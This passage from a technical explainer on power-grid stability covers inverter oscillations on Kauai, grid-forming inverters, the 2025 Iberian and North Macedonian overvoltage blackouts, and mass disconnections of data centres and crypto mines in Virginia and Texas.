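Manufacturers treat inverter control code as intellectual property, so they usually give grid operators a "black-box" model, a compiled program that calculates how a plant responds without showing why. The operator may be able to change a few settings but cannot inspect the rest.

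Dong and colleagues had manufacturers' models for only two of the four battery plants on Kauai, so they used generic models for the others and adjusted them until they matched the recordings. Some of the plants' actual settings were also unknown. Users of the model could not change the speed of the phase-locked loop, so the team needed the inverter manufacturer's help to simulate a slower one. A model adjusted to reproduce one event can be useful for testing remedies, but it may not predict the next one accurately.

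The secrecy matters more when several manufacturers' plants share a grid. A manufacturer can check its own inverter against a simple model of the network, but it normally has no access to its competitors' code. O'Neil (2026), in *With Inverters, an Island Adapts to Changing Physics of Power Grids*, reports that utilities lack precise models and that manufacturers often do not hear how their products performed after installation. A grid operator that has collected every model is therefore best placed to find an interaction, although it understands the individual controllers least.

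Electromagnetic transient simulation solves part of this problem because it can run black-box models from different manufacturers together. When the Kauai team replayed the event, the older type of simulation showed no oscillation at 18 to 20 Hz, but the electromagnetic simulation reproduced both the oscillation and the two source plants swinging against the other two.

But that model covered an island with fewer than 80 network nodes. Simulating even a few seconds of a large grid's operation can take a very long time. Each run also covers only one combination of conditions. If each of ten solar farms can be off, in low sunlight or in strong sunlight, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, even without line outages. AEMO warns that such simulations can miss problems and that finding a problem's cause often takes many more runs.

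The impedance test makes the search much faster because engineers can measure a black-box model once, without seeing its code, and then check it against many grid strengths within seconds. But they must repeat the measurement for each important operating condition, and the result is only as accurate as the model. If a setting at the real plant differs from the one in its model, as fault settings did in South Australia and California, neither method would find an oscillation that depends on that setting.

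Better recordings help check the models if they are fast enough. Dominion Energy, a US utility, first identified an oscillation near its solar plants as 8 Hz, using measurements taken 30 times a second. Faster recordings showed that the true frequency was 22 Hz, which appears as 8 Hz (30 minus 22) at the slower sampling rate. After its own events, the British operator added real-time monitoring for oscillations, published guidance on the damping tests that new plants should pass, and proposed requiring existing plants to submit electromagnetic models. It also planned an online portal where companies could run studies with one another's models without seeing the confidential code.

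### The case for grid-forming inverters

Most of these oscillations ended after engineers adjusted a controller or strengthened the network. Grid-forming inverters offer a more general remedy. They are designed to keep the angle of their own voltage steady for the first few cycles of a disturbance. If the grid's voltage angle suddenly falls behind the inverter's, more power flows out of the inverter immediately, with no need to measure frequency first. This removes much of the delay that caused the oscillation on Kauai. It also gives nearby grid-following inverters a steadier voltage to track.

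The Kauai team first tested grid-forming control in simulation. Converting any one of the three grid-following battery plants, or all of them, stopped the oscillation. Even converting the plant that had not caused the oscillation worked, because it strengthened the grid for the two that had. Grid-forming control also damped the oscillation better than either change in settings.

In the laboratory, engineers then connected a real 800-kilowatt-class inverter of the same model to a computer simulation of the grid on Maui, another Hawaiian island. With its original settings, the inverter oscillated at 18 Hz. Reducing the power response or slowing the phase-locked loop stabilised it in five of seven simulated grids but not in the two weakest. After a software upgrade made the inverter grid-forming, a simulated fault no longer produced a visible 18 Hz oscillation. The published comparison of the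 two types of control used the strongest of the seven grids, so it does not show how weak a grid the upgraded inverter could tolerate.

One of the four plants on Kauai had been grid-forming since 2019. In August 2022, the utility and the owner of one of the two source plants finished converting that plant to grid-forming control. On 2 April 2023 the same oil-fired power station tripped again, at 26.2 MW, compared with 26.1 MW in 2021. The batteries again stopped the fall in frequency, and this time there was no significant oscillation.

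This is unusually good evidence, because real grids rarely repeat an accident so closely, but the two events differed in more than the conversion. A 9.8 MW diesel generator, which would have strengthened the grid, was running in 2023 but not in 2021, and one of the four batteries had since been retired. The simulations and laboratory tests make it likely that the conversion was decisive, but its effect cannot be separated from the generator's using the field event alone.

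Grid-forming control can also supply part of an island's grid when it is cut off from the rest. In July 2024 a brush fire threatened the lines to western Kauai, and the utility deliberately disconnected that area. The converted plant kept a hospital and an evacuation centre supplied overnight, although it was not designed to supply such a large area. The first attempt to reconnect to the main grid failed and briefly interrupted supply. The utility has since corrected the settings and now tests reconnection every month.

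By 2026, the grid operators AEMO, ERCOT and MISO, the last of which serves the midwestern US, were also using or proposing versions of a NERC specification for grid-forming plants. Its main test simulates a plant that supplies a load alongside another voltage source, then disconnects that source. The plant passes if it maintains the voltage. Hawaiian Electric now plans two synchronous condensers on Maui, down from six in an earlier planning case, partly because studies found that grid-forming batteries would improve stability more.

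### Current limits, strong grids and new interactions

Grid-forming inverters have the same current limits as other inverters, so they cannot always hold their voltage during a fault. On 4 January 2024, a wrong relay setting left a fault at a power station on Kauai uncleared for several seconds. The two grid-forming plants supplied 1.1 and 1.2 times their rated current, and one later tripped when the voltage fell further. Its owner has since installed a fix. The other plant stayed connected through a severe voltage drop for the five seconds the utility's rules required.

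Grid-following plants on Kauai have also tripped during faults, but Hoke and colleagues think the problem may be harder to solve with grid-forming control, because a device designed to hold its voltage naturally delivers more current when the grid's voltage falls. The utility is waiting for better ride-through before it converts a third plant.

Strong grids present a different difficulty. The formula for power transfer between two voltages, introduced in the account of South Australia, shows why. With both voltages at 1 per unit, the power that an angle difference δ produces is

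P = sin δ / X

where X is the reactance between the inverter's internal voltage and the grid. Suppose that the grid's angle suddenly shifts by 10 degrees. If X is 0.6 per unit, the inverter's power changes by about 0.29 per unit. If X is only 0.2, as it might be on a strong grid, the change is 0.87 per unit, which could push a loaded inverter past its current limit. The same sensitivity increases the loop gain of its power control. A grid-following inverter tends to become unstable when the grid is too weak, whereas a grid-forming inverter may have trouble when the grid is too strong. Designers can add "virtual" reactance in software or slow the power control, but this reduces some of the support that makes the inverter useful. Kauai offers little evidence on the question, because its grid is small and weak, and its records include no major jump in voltage angle that engineers have examined.

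Grid-forming inverters can also interact with one another or with their own plant controllers. After the conversion on Kauai, a 1 Hz oscillation occurred with two grid-forming plants in service, which had different manufacturers and control designs. *Analysis of 1 Hz Oscillations Induced by Grid-Forming Plant in Kaua'i* traces it to one plant, probably to the central controller that sends commands to its inverters. Grid-forming control does not remove the delay in those commands. If the central controller was the cause, the weakness was probably similar to the one at the Texas wind plant in 2011, where a slower controller sent commands to inverters that respond almost at once.

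Hoke and colleagues also mention a brief, small oscillation between the two plants, which engineers were still investigating in May 2026 and did not regard as a threat to stability. The utility plans to keep both plants in grid-forming mode and to add two more grid-forming batteries, of 35 and 43 MW, on an island whose peak demand is about 82 MW.

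## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds, and some 55 million people lost power. Restoring supply took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The grid had oscillated twice in the half hour before the collapse. Both oscillations had died away by then, but the steps operators took to stop them had raised the voltage. High voltage then tripped one generator after another.

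ENTSO-E set up a panel of experts from grid operators and regulators, which published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report on the causes in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the Iberian blackout was the first in continental Europe in which generators tripped in a chain as voltage rose.

### Two oscillations and a lightly loaded grid

The day was mild and sunny. Wind and solar plants, mostly in the south-west, produced about 70 per cent of Spain's electricity, and the country was exporting up to 5,000 MW. In *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, the engineer Janusz Bialek (2026) concludes that inertia was adequate and played no part in the collapse. Voltage control was weaker, because only ten conventional power stations were automatically adjusting their reactive power to hold the voltage, and few of them were in the south-west. Reactive power does not travel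 far, so stations elsewhere could do little to control the voltage there.

Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish grid, had planned to have one more generating unit. When presenting the factual report, Gouverneur (2025) explained in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* that a unit in Andalusia became unavailable on the evening of 27 April. Another unit replaced it overnight. In the morning, Red Eléctrica decided after security assessments that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. It later told another plant to start, but that plant could not connect before the blackout.

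From about 09:00, the voltage fluctuated more than usual. Shortly after 10:30, it came close to 435 kilovolts (kV) in part of the nominally 400 kV network.

The first oscillation began at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes. Voltage, power and frequency swung at 0.63 Hz, or once every 1.6 seconds, mainly within Spain and Portugal. Bialek attributes it to the controls of one renewable plant, which the official reports do not name. The second oscillation began at 12:19 and lasted about three minutes, at a much slower 0.21 Hz. Generators in Iberia were swinging against generators in eastern Europe, a pattern engineers already knew well. Many large generators have power system stabilisers, controls that damp such swings, but some large Spanish units had none, and the stabilisers in place did not damp the swings enough.

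Following an agreed procedure, Spanish and French operators reconnected transmission lines in Spain to strengthen the network, reduced exports to France, and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a fixed amount of power. Because voltage had dipped during the oscillations, operators also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power.

These measures stopped the oscillations, but most of them also pushed voltage up. Disconnecting a reactor does so directly. Reconnecting lines and reducing exports do so because each line then carries less power. A line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power, while the amount it consumes grows with the square of its current. Suppose that a line produces 60 Mvar and consumes 120 Mvar when it carries 800 MW. If operators connect an identical line beside it, each carries 400 MW and consumes only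 30 Mvar:

One line: 120 − 60 = 60 Mvar absorbed

Two lines: 2 × (60 − 30) = 60 Mvar supplied

The network now has 120 Mvar more to dispose of, although no generator or customer has changed anything.

By 12:32 the oscillations had gone and voltage on the 400 kV network was below 420 kV, within the normal range.

### The last 90 seconds

Over the next 48 seconds, before the larger losses began, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar plants lost another 208 MW, for reasons the panel could not establish. Net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems tripped and partly because some appliances draw more power at higher voltage.

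| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off wind, solar and solar-thermal plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar and solar-thermal plants at two substations in Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins | Many more trips |
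| 12:33:20.5 | The link to Morocco trips on low frequency | |
| 12:33:21.5 | Relays open the alternating-current lines to France | |
| 12:33:24.0 | The direct-current link to France stops | |

Reports often say that the grid had lost 2.5 GW of generation by 12:33:18. That total includes the 317 MW increase in net demand and leaves out the 500 MW that large plants had already cut from their output. The true loss may have been larger, because the change in frequency suggests that the third group of trips removed more than 1,100 MW.

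The Granada transformer tripped when voltage on the 400 kV network was only 417.9 kV, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, a detailed summary of the factual report. Its relay measured voltage on the transformer's 220 kV side. At the nominal ratio, 417.9 kV corresponds to 230 kV on that side, well under Spain's upper limit of 245 kV for the 220 kV network. Either the transformer's tap setting and local flows of reactive power had raised the voltage further, or the relay's limit was too low.

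Several plants often share such a connection through a collector substation, which may belong to another company. An independent engineering analysis, *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), argues that sustained overvoltage at these substations caused the disconnections and that transmission operators could not see it. Operators could therefore see an acceptable voltage in the control room while nearby plants were about to trip.

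In Badajoz, a recorder showed 435.4 kV at the first trip. The panel cautioned that the trip may have affected this reading, because the instrument calculates each value over a short window. The factual report could not explain the Badajoz trips. Bialek, writing after the final report, attributes them to overvoltage but says the panel never established the cause of most trips in the third group.

The blackout nevertheless followed the overall pattern of a cascade, with plants tripping in succession and voltage rising between one group of trips and the next. It also partly resembled the common-mode trips in California and Texas, because unsuitable relay settings at many plants made each step more likely.

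### How losing generators raised the voltage

The Spanish renewable plants were mostly absorbing reactive power, so when one tripped, the surplus of reactive power grew and voltage rose. If the rise took a neighbouring plant past its own limit, that plant also tripped and stopped absorbing reactive power. Losing a conventional power station tends to lower voltage instead, because such stations often supply reactive power.

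The power factor of a plant determines how much reactive power accompanies its output. It is the ratio of active power to total apparent power, so a plant with a power factor of 1 exchanges no reactive power at all. As an illustration, suppose that the 727 MW lost in Badajoz had a power factor of 0.98:

Q = 727 × √(1 / 0.98² − 1) ≈ 148 Mvar

The resulting rise in voltage is roughly this amount divided by the short-circuit strength of the grid. With an assumed strength of 10,000 megavolt-amperes,

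148 / 10,000 ≈ 1.5 per cent

which is about 6 kV on a 400 kV network. Gouverneur gives the last control-room readings at two Badajoz busbars as about 430 kV. Adding 6 kV takes the voltage to 436 kV, just past the limit up to which the older rules required plants to stay connected. The power factor and the grid strength are assumptions, but the example shows that losing a few hundred megawatts could use up the remaining margin.

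The trips also raised voltage in a second way. The lost plants had been sending power across Spain, so after each trip the lines leaving the south-west carried less power. Those lines then consumed less reactive power, as in the example of the two lines, which raised the voltage further.

After 12:33:18, voltage rose sharply across southern Spain and then in Portugal, where nothing had yet tripped. So many generators disconnected that a shortage of power developed as well. Frequency fell in Iberia but stayed near 50 Hz in the rest of Europe, and Iberian rotors fell further behind French ones. South Australia had lost synchronism with Victoria in much the same way in 2016. The direct-current link made the shortage slightly worse because its fixed-power setting kept it exporting to France until the end.

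More inertia would have slowed the fall in frequency but would not have absorbed reactive power. In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal still lost synchronism when the grid had more inertia, which weakens the popular argument that a shortage of it caused the blackout. Conventional power stations may still have mattered, because they can also control voltage.

### Why nothing held the voltage down

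The panel found no single root cause. Its simulations showed that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so most of the causes it identified concern equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power but did not. The rest concern plants that disconnected too readily.

Renewable plants were the largest unused resource for controlling voltage. Their inverters can vary reactive power in response to voltage, but Spanish rules required them to keep a fixed power factor. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides summarising the panel's findings, explains that their reactive power therefore followed their active power, regardless of voltage. When the large plants cut their output by 500 MW after 12:32, they absorbed about 100 Mvar less reactive power, at a power factor of 0.98. This happened before any large plant had tripped. Some plants had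 no limit on how fast they could change output, and the panel compared the effect of such a change on voltage to that of switching equipment on the network.

Conventional power stations were supposed to respond to voltage, but several absorbed less reactive power than Red Eléctrica's reference values required. Under the Spanish rule, a station had to meet its reference at least 75 per cent of the time, and some did not. The panel's figure is a share of time, although Bialek describes these stations as delivering less than 75 per cent of the reactive power requested. Because the rule measured time, a station could comply over a month and still contribute little during the minute when it was most needed. The rule also did not specify how quickly a station should respond, and stations that missed the target faced no financial penalty.

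Shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the rest during the oscillations. Connecting reactors had helped to steady the voltage earlier, but there was no longer enough time for operators to choose which ones to connect and switch them in. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically when voltage rises quickly. Transformers with adjustable ratios could not compensate either, because their controls have a built-in delay to avoid wear.

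Spain also allowed unusually high voltages. European 400 kV networks commonly operate between 380 and 420 kV, and Portugal kept to that upper limit, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV in transient conditions. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. This left a margin of at most 5 kV between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators were allowed to disconnect, less than the rise in the Badajoz example. If operators had kept voltage below 420 kV, the margin would have been at least 15 kV. On a grid with the same assumed strength, it would take a sudden loss of about 375 Mvar in one area to raise the voltage by 15 kV.

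Many plants disconnected before the voltage reached even those limits. The panel found overvoltage relays with thresholds below the required values, and some tripped at once instead of allowing a short spike to pass. It also found that some local networks linking plants to the grid had voltage controls unsuited to the needs of the wider system. As in California in 2017, the voltage at a plant's equipment could be considerably higher than at its connection to the grid. Investigators therefore need to know the voltage at the relay itself, not just that the transmission network was at 420 kV, to judge whether the relay was wrongly set.

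Rooftop solar systems, which the operators could not observe, added to the problem. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that they tripped as transmission voltage rose. Each trip increased the power that local networks drew from the transmission system. Together with lower output from large plants in the south-west, this left some transmission lines carrying less power. The panel could not count the tripped systems directly, so their share of the 317 MW remains uncertain.

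Portugal's renewable plants larger than 1 MW help to control voltage, and no generator there tripped until Spain's voltage was already rising out of control. Portugal's tighter voltage limit may also have helped, so comparing the two countries cannot establish how much difference the renewable plants made on their own.

### Why load shedding could not stop it

Load shedding began at about 12:33:19 and worked as designed in Spain and Portugal. But it responds only to low frequency. The shortage of power resulted from overvoltage, which disconnecting customers did nothing to reverse.

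Load shedding probably raised the voltage further. Customers' motors and transformers absorb reactive power, and so do the lines when they carry power to those customers. Disconnecting customers removes both kinds of absorption. AEMO had found the same danger when it tested a faster load-shedding scheme for South Australia, and overvoltage also contributed to a second wave of data-centre disconnections in Virginia. Bialek reports, however, that blocking load shedding would not have saved the Iberian grid, because the cascade had gone too far to stop by the time frequency fell low enough to trigger it.

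Other European safeguards also did not account for brief overvoltage. Voltage in Spain stayed above 1.1 per unit, or 440 kV, for 16 seconds. On ENTSO-E's incident classification scale, high voltage is a violation only after 30 seconds, so Spain had no voltage violation, according to an extract from the final report in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). The oscillations did not count as violations either. The only voltage violation on the scale was in France, which lost about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear plant.

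### The dispute over responsibility

Within two months, the Spanish government and Red Eléctrica had both concluded that overvoltage caused the blackout. They and the power companies disagreed about who should have controlled the voltage.

According to pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026), the government's June 2025 report described an overvoltage event with several causes and found that the system had too little dynamic voltage control. The government also denied that its reliance on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants had exposed the grid to a blackout.

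Red Eléctrica (2025) said that a series of events had gone far beyond the N-1 criterion and that some generators had disconnected incorrectly. It recommended that all types of generation provide dynamic voltage control. The panel's findings support much of this, since conventional stations had underperformed and many relays had unsuitable settings. The N-1 argument is less conclusive, because the Granada transformer was a single element carrying 355 MW, and a grid that met the criterion at that moment should have survived losing it. Red Eléctrica could answer that output had already been falling across the country for almost a minute.

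EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) placed more emphasis on how the grid was run. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the technical review by EPRI, an American research institute. It describes a long-standing problem with voltage control, including earlier disconnections of both generators and customers by high voltage. EPRI found that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled for 28 April was the lowest of 2025. Operators had also made more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning, and EPRI warned that rapid switching can outpace the software that helps operators judge its consequences.

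EPRI was also more critical than the panel, which considered the response to the oscillations successful. EPRI calculated that damping had been close to zero during the oscillations, and argued that reconnecting lines generally damps swings between regions less effectively than starting machines with properly tuned stabilisers. It asked why operators had not used hydroelectric plants, which start much faster than gas-fired ones.

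These are reasonable questions, but EPRI relied partly on recordings from Iberdrola, which had an interest in the answers, and stated that it was not assigning blame. Its review also lists weaknesses on the generators' side, such as missing stabilisers. Several Spanish generating companies and local network companies were slow to give the panel good data, and some was still missing when the factual report appeared.

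The solar industry replied that its plants had only operated as required. The rules did not allow renewables to control voltage, although they were technically able to, according to Strategic Energy's *The ENTSO-E report issued today does not blame renewables for the blackout* (2025). The panel's account of renewable plants running at a fixed power factor supports this. It does not clear every renewable plant, because some had protection set below the required limits and the first oscillation came from converter controls in southern Spain.

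PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables. This is fair as a summary of the technology's potential, but on the day of the blackout, renewable plants had replaced conventional stations that would have regulated voltage, and the rules prevented the renewable plants from doing so. Bialek attributes the underlying failure to Spain's having concentrated on building renewable plants and paid less attention to changing how it ran the grid.

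The panel expressly left liability to national authorities. It did not decide whether Red Eléctrica should have scheduled another power station, or which companies had broken the law. In April 2026 the CNMC, Spain's energy and competition regulator, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica over alleged "very serious" breaches, including in how it scheduled generation and issued instructions. The CNMC also opened several proceedings against the large power companies over alleged "serious" breaches. None had produced a result by August 2026, when Bialek's paper appeared.

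### The overvoltage blackout in North Macedonia

Less than three weeks after the Iberian collapse, high voltage blacked out most of North Macedonia. At 04:59 on Sunday 18 May 2025, the country's 110 kV network, which supplies all its customers, lost its connection to the 400 kV network. The 400 kV network stayed live throughout, but about 79 per cent of demand lost supply, according to ENTSO-E's *18 May blackout in North Macedonia* (2025).

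The North Macedonian incident of 18 May 2025 happened at night, so solar output cannot explain it. On mild spring nights few households use heating or air conditioning, so lines are lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. The upper limit in North Macedonia was 420 kV, with up to 440 kV allowed for short periods. According to ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026), voltage exceeded 440 kV almost every day from mid-April and approached 450 kV at several substations on 18 May.

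Relays protected the transformers between the two networks by disconnecting them. Transformers at Bitola and Skopje tripped at 02:26. Operators had both back in service by 02:52, but the Bitola transformer tripped again at 02:59 and the Skopje one at 03:34, and attempts to reconnect them failed. The last connection between the networks was lost at 04:59. Each relay had protected its own transformer, but the combined disconnections cut off the customers. ENTSO-E's panel recommended a protection strategy for the whole system, separate from the protection of individual equipment.

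The two blackouts had the same physical cause but developed at very different speeds. Spanish operators had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power but too little time to connect it. Operators in North Macedonia had two and a half hours from the first trip, but their network had no shunt reactors, and its ageing power stations could absorb only a limited amount of reactive power. They had already disconnected one line and changed some transformer protection settings. The regional security analysis had predicted that voltage would exceed its limit at every 400 kV substation in the country.

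The emergency plan, like Spain's, focused on low frequency. To restore supply, operators disconnected two lines that were bringing in more reactive power from neighbouring countries. Power was available to all customers again by 07:47.

MEPSO, the national grid operator, has since had large solar plants absorb reactive power at night, when their inverters would otherwise be idle. It has also ordered a 150 Mvar reactor with automatic voltage control, due in 2027. On a grid as strong as the one assumed in the Badajoz example, a reactor of that size would lower voltage by about 6 kV, so it could not bring 450 kV down to 420 kV on its own. Neighbouring countries have similar problems at night and plan further reactors.

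### New rules in Spain and recommendations for Europe

Spain had been working on new voltage rules before the blackout. On 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout, the regulator approved a revised version of the main one, Operational Procedure 7.4 (Strategic Energy, 2025). In October Red Eléctrica began to implement the new system and to authorise renewable plants to control voltage. Further rules to strengthen voltage control followed by early 2026. According to *Voltage at the edge*, by the consultancy Ricardo, the regulator had also proposed a market in which Red Eléctrica would contract for reactive power capacity, which would give plants a financial reason to provide it.

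Under voltage control, a plant absorbs more reactive power as voltage rises, even if its active output is falling. If the 727 MW of generation in Badajoz had stayed connected and increased its absorption from 148 to 240 Mvar (a power factor of about 0.95), the extra 92 Mvar would have lowered voltage there by nearly 4 kV on the same assumed grid. The benefit depends on the plant staying connected, so relay settings have to change as well.

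When many inverter plants correct the same voltage after a delay, they can also keep it swinging, as the oscillations in Texas and Victoria showed. Bialek warns that engineers understand individual inverters well but not the combined behaviour of thousands, so Spain will have to tune and monitor the new voltage controls across whole regions.

At the European level, the panel's final report proposed changes that would affect connection requirements as well as daily operation:

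| Weakness in April 2025 | Recommendation in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Renewables on fixed power factor | Use voltage control wherever possible |
| Manually switched reactors | Connect and disconnect them automatically |
| Spain's limit of 435 kV | Apply the common range of 380 to 420 kV |
| Sudden changes in plant output | Limit the rate of change through connection rules or controller settings |
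| Relays that tripped too early | Check settings against the needs of the system |
| Rooftop systems that tripped on high voltage | Require small solar systems to ride through it |
| Load shedding based only on frequency | Add defences against rapid changes in voltage |

The panel also wanted load-shedding relays to avoid disconnecting local lines that are sending solar power to the grid. Britain lost much of the benefit of load shedding in 2019 by disconnecting such lines.

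The panel found that the causes resembled those of a 2024 disturbance in south-eastern Europe, and it amended two recommendations from that investigation. Its recommendations are voluntary, and it has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them. Changes to connection rules also tend to apply to new plants first, as Germany found with its solar inverters. For plants already in service, the panel asked grid operators to investigate every unexpected trip, including those on ordinary days, so that they find a wrong setting before many plants with the same setting trip together.

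## Data centres that disconnect together, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, faults on power lines in northern Virginia have caused dozens of data centres to switch to their own batteries and generators at the same time. This removes demand from the grid, whereas most of the disturbances described so far removed generation. The largest loss of demand, in July 2026, was about 3,800 MW, more than twice the largest solar loss in Texas or California.

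A sudden loss of demand raises both frequency and voltage. Load shedding probably raised voltage in this way in Spain in 2025. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review of the first Virginia event, notes that planners had long prepared for large losses of generation but not for losses of demand on this scale.

### How backup supplies leave the grid and return

A data centre protects its servers with uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs). When grid voltage falls, the UPSs take over almost instantly, so the servers keep running but stop drawing power from the grid. The UPSs' stored energy lasts through a brief dip or, in a longer outage, until a backup generator has started.

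How soon that customer returns depends on the design. NERC describes three patterns:

| Design | What supplies the servers | Return to the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Battery UPS | Batteries | Automatic, soon after voltage recovers |
| Diesel rotary UPS | A flywheel, then a diesel engine | Late, usually by hand |
| Battery UPS with a dip counter | Batteries, then backup generators | Automatic at first, but only by hand once the count reaches its limit |

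A battery UPS can return a data centre's load to the grid quickly because its power electronics only have to switch the supply back. Some data centres use central units of 2 to 5 MW, and others use thousands of 3 to 4 kW units in the server racks. With either design, the grid loses the demand only briefly, much as it loses a solar plant's output during momentary cessation.

A rotary UPS keeps a generator turning with a flywheel, which stores little energy. The diesel engine therefore has to start as soon as the voltage dips, before anyone can know whether the dip will last. Voltage usually returns to normal within a tenth of a second, but by then the changeover to diesel has begun, and staff typically have to reverse it.

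The third design also counts voltage dips. If several occur in a short period, typically three in a minute, the control system treats the grid as unreliable and keeps the data centre on backup power until someone reconnects it. Owners can add this counter to central or rack-level units.

Servers need this protection even during faults that relays clear normally. Bauer (2025) reports in *Data Center Event*, a presentation on the 2024 loss, that data-centre designs follow the ITIC curve, an industry guide to the voltages that computer equipment should tolerate. Under the curve, equipment should keep working through a complete loss of voltage for up to 20 milliseconds, or a fall to 70 per cent of normal for up to half a second. Many transmission faults cause worse voltage drops than these at nearby sites.

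### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia and became a permanent short circuit. Relays cleared the fault in 42 milliseconds, and automatic reclosers then tried to put the line back into service.

The reclosers were set to try three times. On the first attempt both ends of the line reconnected together, and on the later ones each end tried separately. Every attempt reconnected the grid to the same short circuit, so one failed arrester produced six voltage dips:

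| Dip | Time after the first | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 seconds | 42 milliseconds | Arrester failure |
| 2 | 0.5 seconds | 66 milliseconds | Both ends reclose |
| 3 | 15.9 seconds | 58 milliseconds | First end recloses |
| 4 | 21.3 seconds | 50 milliseconds | Second end recloses |
| 5 | 76.2 seconds | 66 milliseconds | First end recloses |
| 6 | 81.7 seconds | 59 milliseconds | Second end recloses |

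Voltage in the area fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit during the six faults, low enough each time to justify data centres switching to batteries. But the dips lasted only 341 milliseconds in total, and relays cleared every fault correctly.

The third dip came 15.9 seconds after the first, well inside the one-minute window, so counters with the typical setting reached their limit. At that moment about 1,260 MW of demand, 84 per cent of the total loss of about 1,500 MW, left the grid and stayed off for hours. All of the lost demand came from data centres, and no utility equipment had disconnected any of them.

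Most of this loss required both automatic schemes. If the battery supplies had not counted dips, they could have returned to the grid after each one. Without the later reclosing attempts, voltage would have dipped only twice, too few times to trigger a counter set to three. Reclosing is sensible because most faults on overhead lines are temporary, and repeated dips can be a sign of a failing supply, so it is also sensible to count them. The wind turbines that stopped in South Australia in 2016 used similar logic, and a recloser contributed to their count too.

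NERC learned of the counters only afterwards. According to Bauer's slides, investigators could not at first explain why the demand had not returned. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, then told them that data centres "lockout" after a certain number of events. It also said that cooling becomes critical after a voltage disturbance, so operators cannot consider only the servers.

The loss was mainly a common-mode trip. It came from about 60 separate connections at 25 to 30 substations. The largest was only 85 MW, too small to worry a grid operator by itself. Together, the disconnections raised frequency to 60.047 Hz and voltage to 1.07 per unit. Frequency took about four minutes to settle, and operators switched off capacitor banks to bring the voltage down.

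NERC warned that uncontrolled reconnection could also be a problem, because a large load returning at once can upset both voltage and the balance between generation and demand. That did not happen in 2024.

### Crypto mines in Texas

Texas had already seen many smaller losses of load, mostly at crypto mines, which are warehouses of computers that perform calculations to earn cryptocurrency. Wharton (2025), in *NERC Lessons Learned / Incident Reviews*, notes that these sites typically have no UPS or backup generators. When voltage falls to about 0.7 per unit, many of the machines stop within milliseconds and then restart in stages.

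*ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) lists 24 such events between November 2023 and January 2025. In four, the fault had disconnected the line supplying the mines, so the mines could not have stayed on. In the others, most of the mines still had a working connection but cut their demand.

The drop in demand depended heavily on the type of fault. A transmission line carries three alternating voltages, called phases, and most faults affect only one of them. In central Texas, single-phase faults cut the affected mines' demand by 17 to 40 per cent, while the two events with three-phase faults cut it by about two-thirds. One of those two events also disconnected a mine's supply line.

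Single-phase faults can also look deceptively mild. Suppose that one phase falls to 0.55 per unit and the other two stay at 1. If their angles do not change, the balanced voltage that planners use in conventional simulations is the average of the three:

(0.55 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.85 per unit

A computer connected to the faulted phase receives only 0.55 of normal voltage, well below the level at which miners tend to stop. Gravois found large load reductions at balanced voltages as high as 0.85 of normal and suggested that the low voltage on the faulted phase explains them.

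But voltage alone does not explain the pattern. During a fault on 6 April 2024, four mines in far west Texas all had a balanced voltage of 0.804 per unit. Three lost all their demand, while the fourth lost only 24 per cent. The same three also shut down completely in several other events, which led ERCOT to suspect protection inside the sites that trips when the phases are unequal. ERCOT could not see these protections, and its models did not include them.

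A larger loss of demand in Texas, on 7 December 2022, was mostly unrelated to computing. A breaker failed, a three-phase fault lasted 19 cycles (about a third of a second), and hundreds of customers cut their demand by a combined 1,560 MW. Oil and gas sites accounted for about 420 MW, and ten large electronic loads for 162 MW. Grid size strongly affects how far frequency moves after such a loss. Frequency rose to 60.235 Hz, about five times the rise that a similar loss caused in 2024 on the much larger eastern grid.

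Gravois estimated that a three-phase fault on the 345,000-volt network in far west Texas could remove 1,000 MW or more of large electronic demand. ERCOT later reviewed about 20,000 MW of large customers seeking to connect and found four groups that could each cause more than 5,000 MW of demand to trip under certain faults, according to the Miami Herald. ERCOT's predictions concern projects that were still waiting to connect, and they depend on how the owners set their equipment. A 5,000 MW loss of demand would be nearly twice the sudden loss of generation for which Texas plans.

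### The two waves of 22 July 2026

Virginia had a second loss of about 1,500 MW on 17 February 2025 and a much larger one in the summer of 2026. Both occurred in the service area of the utility Dominion, part of the grid that PJM operates across the mid-Atlantic states and parts of the Midwest.

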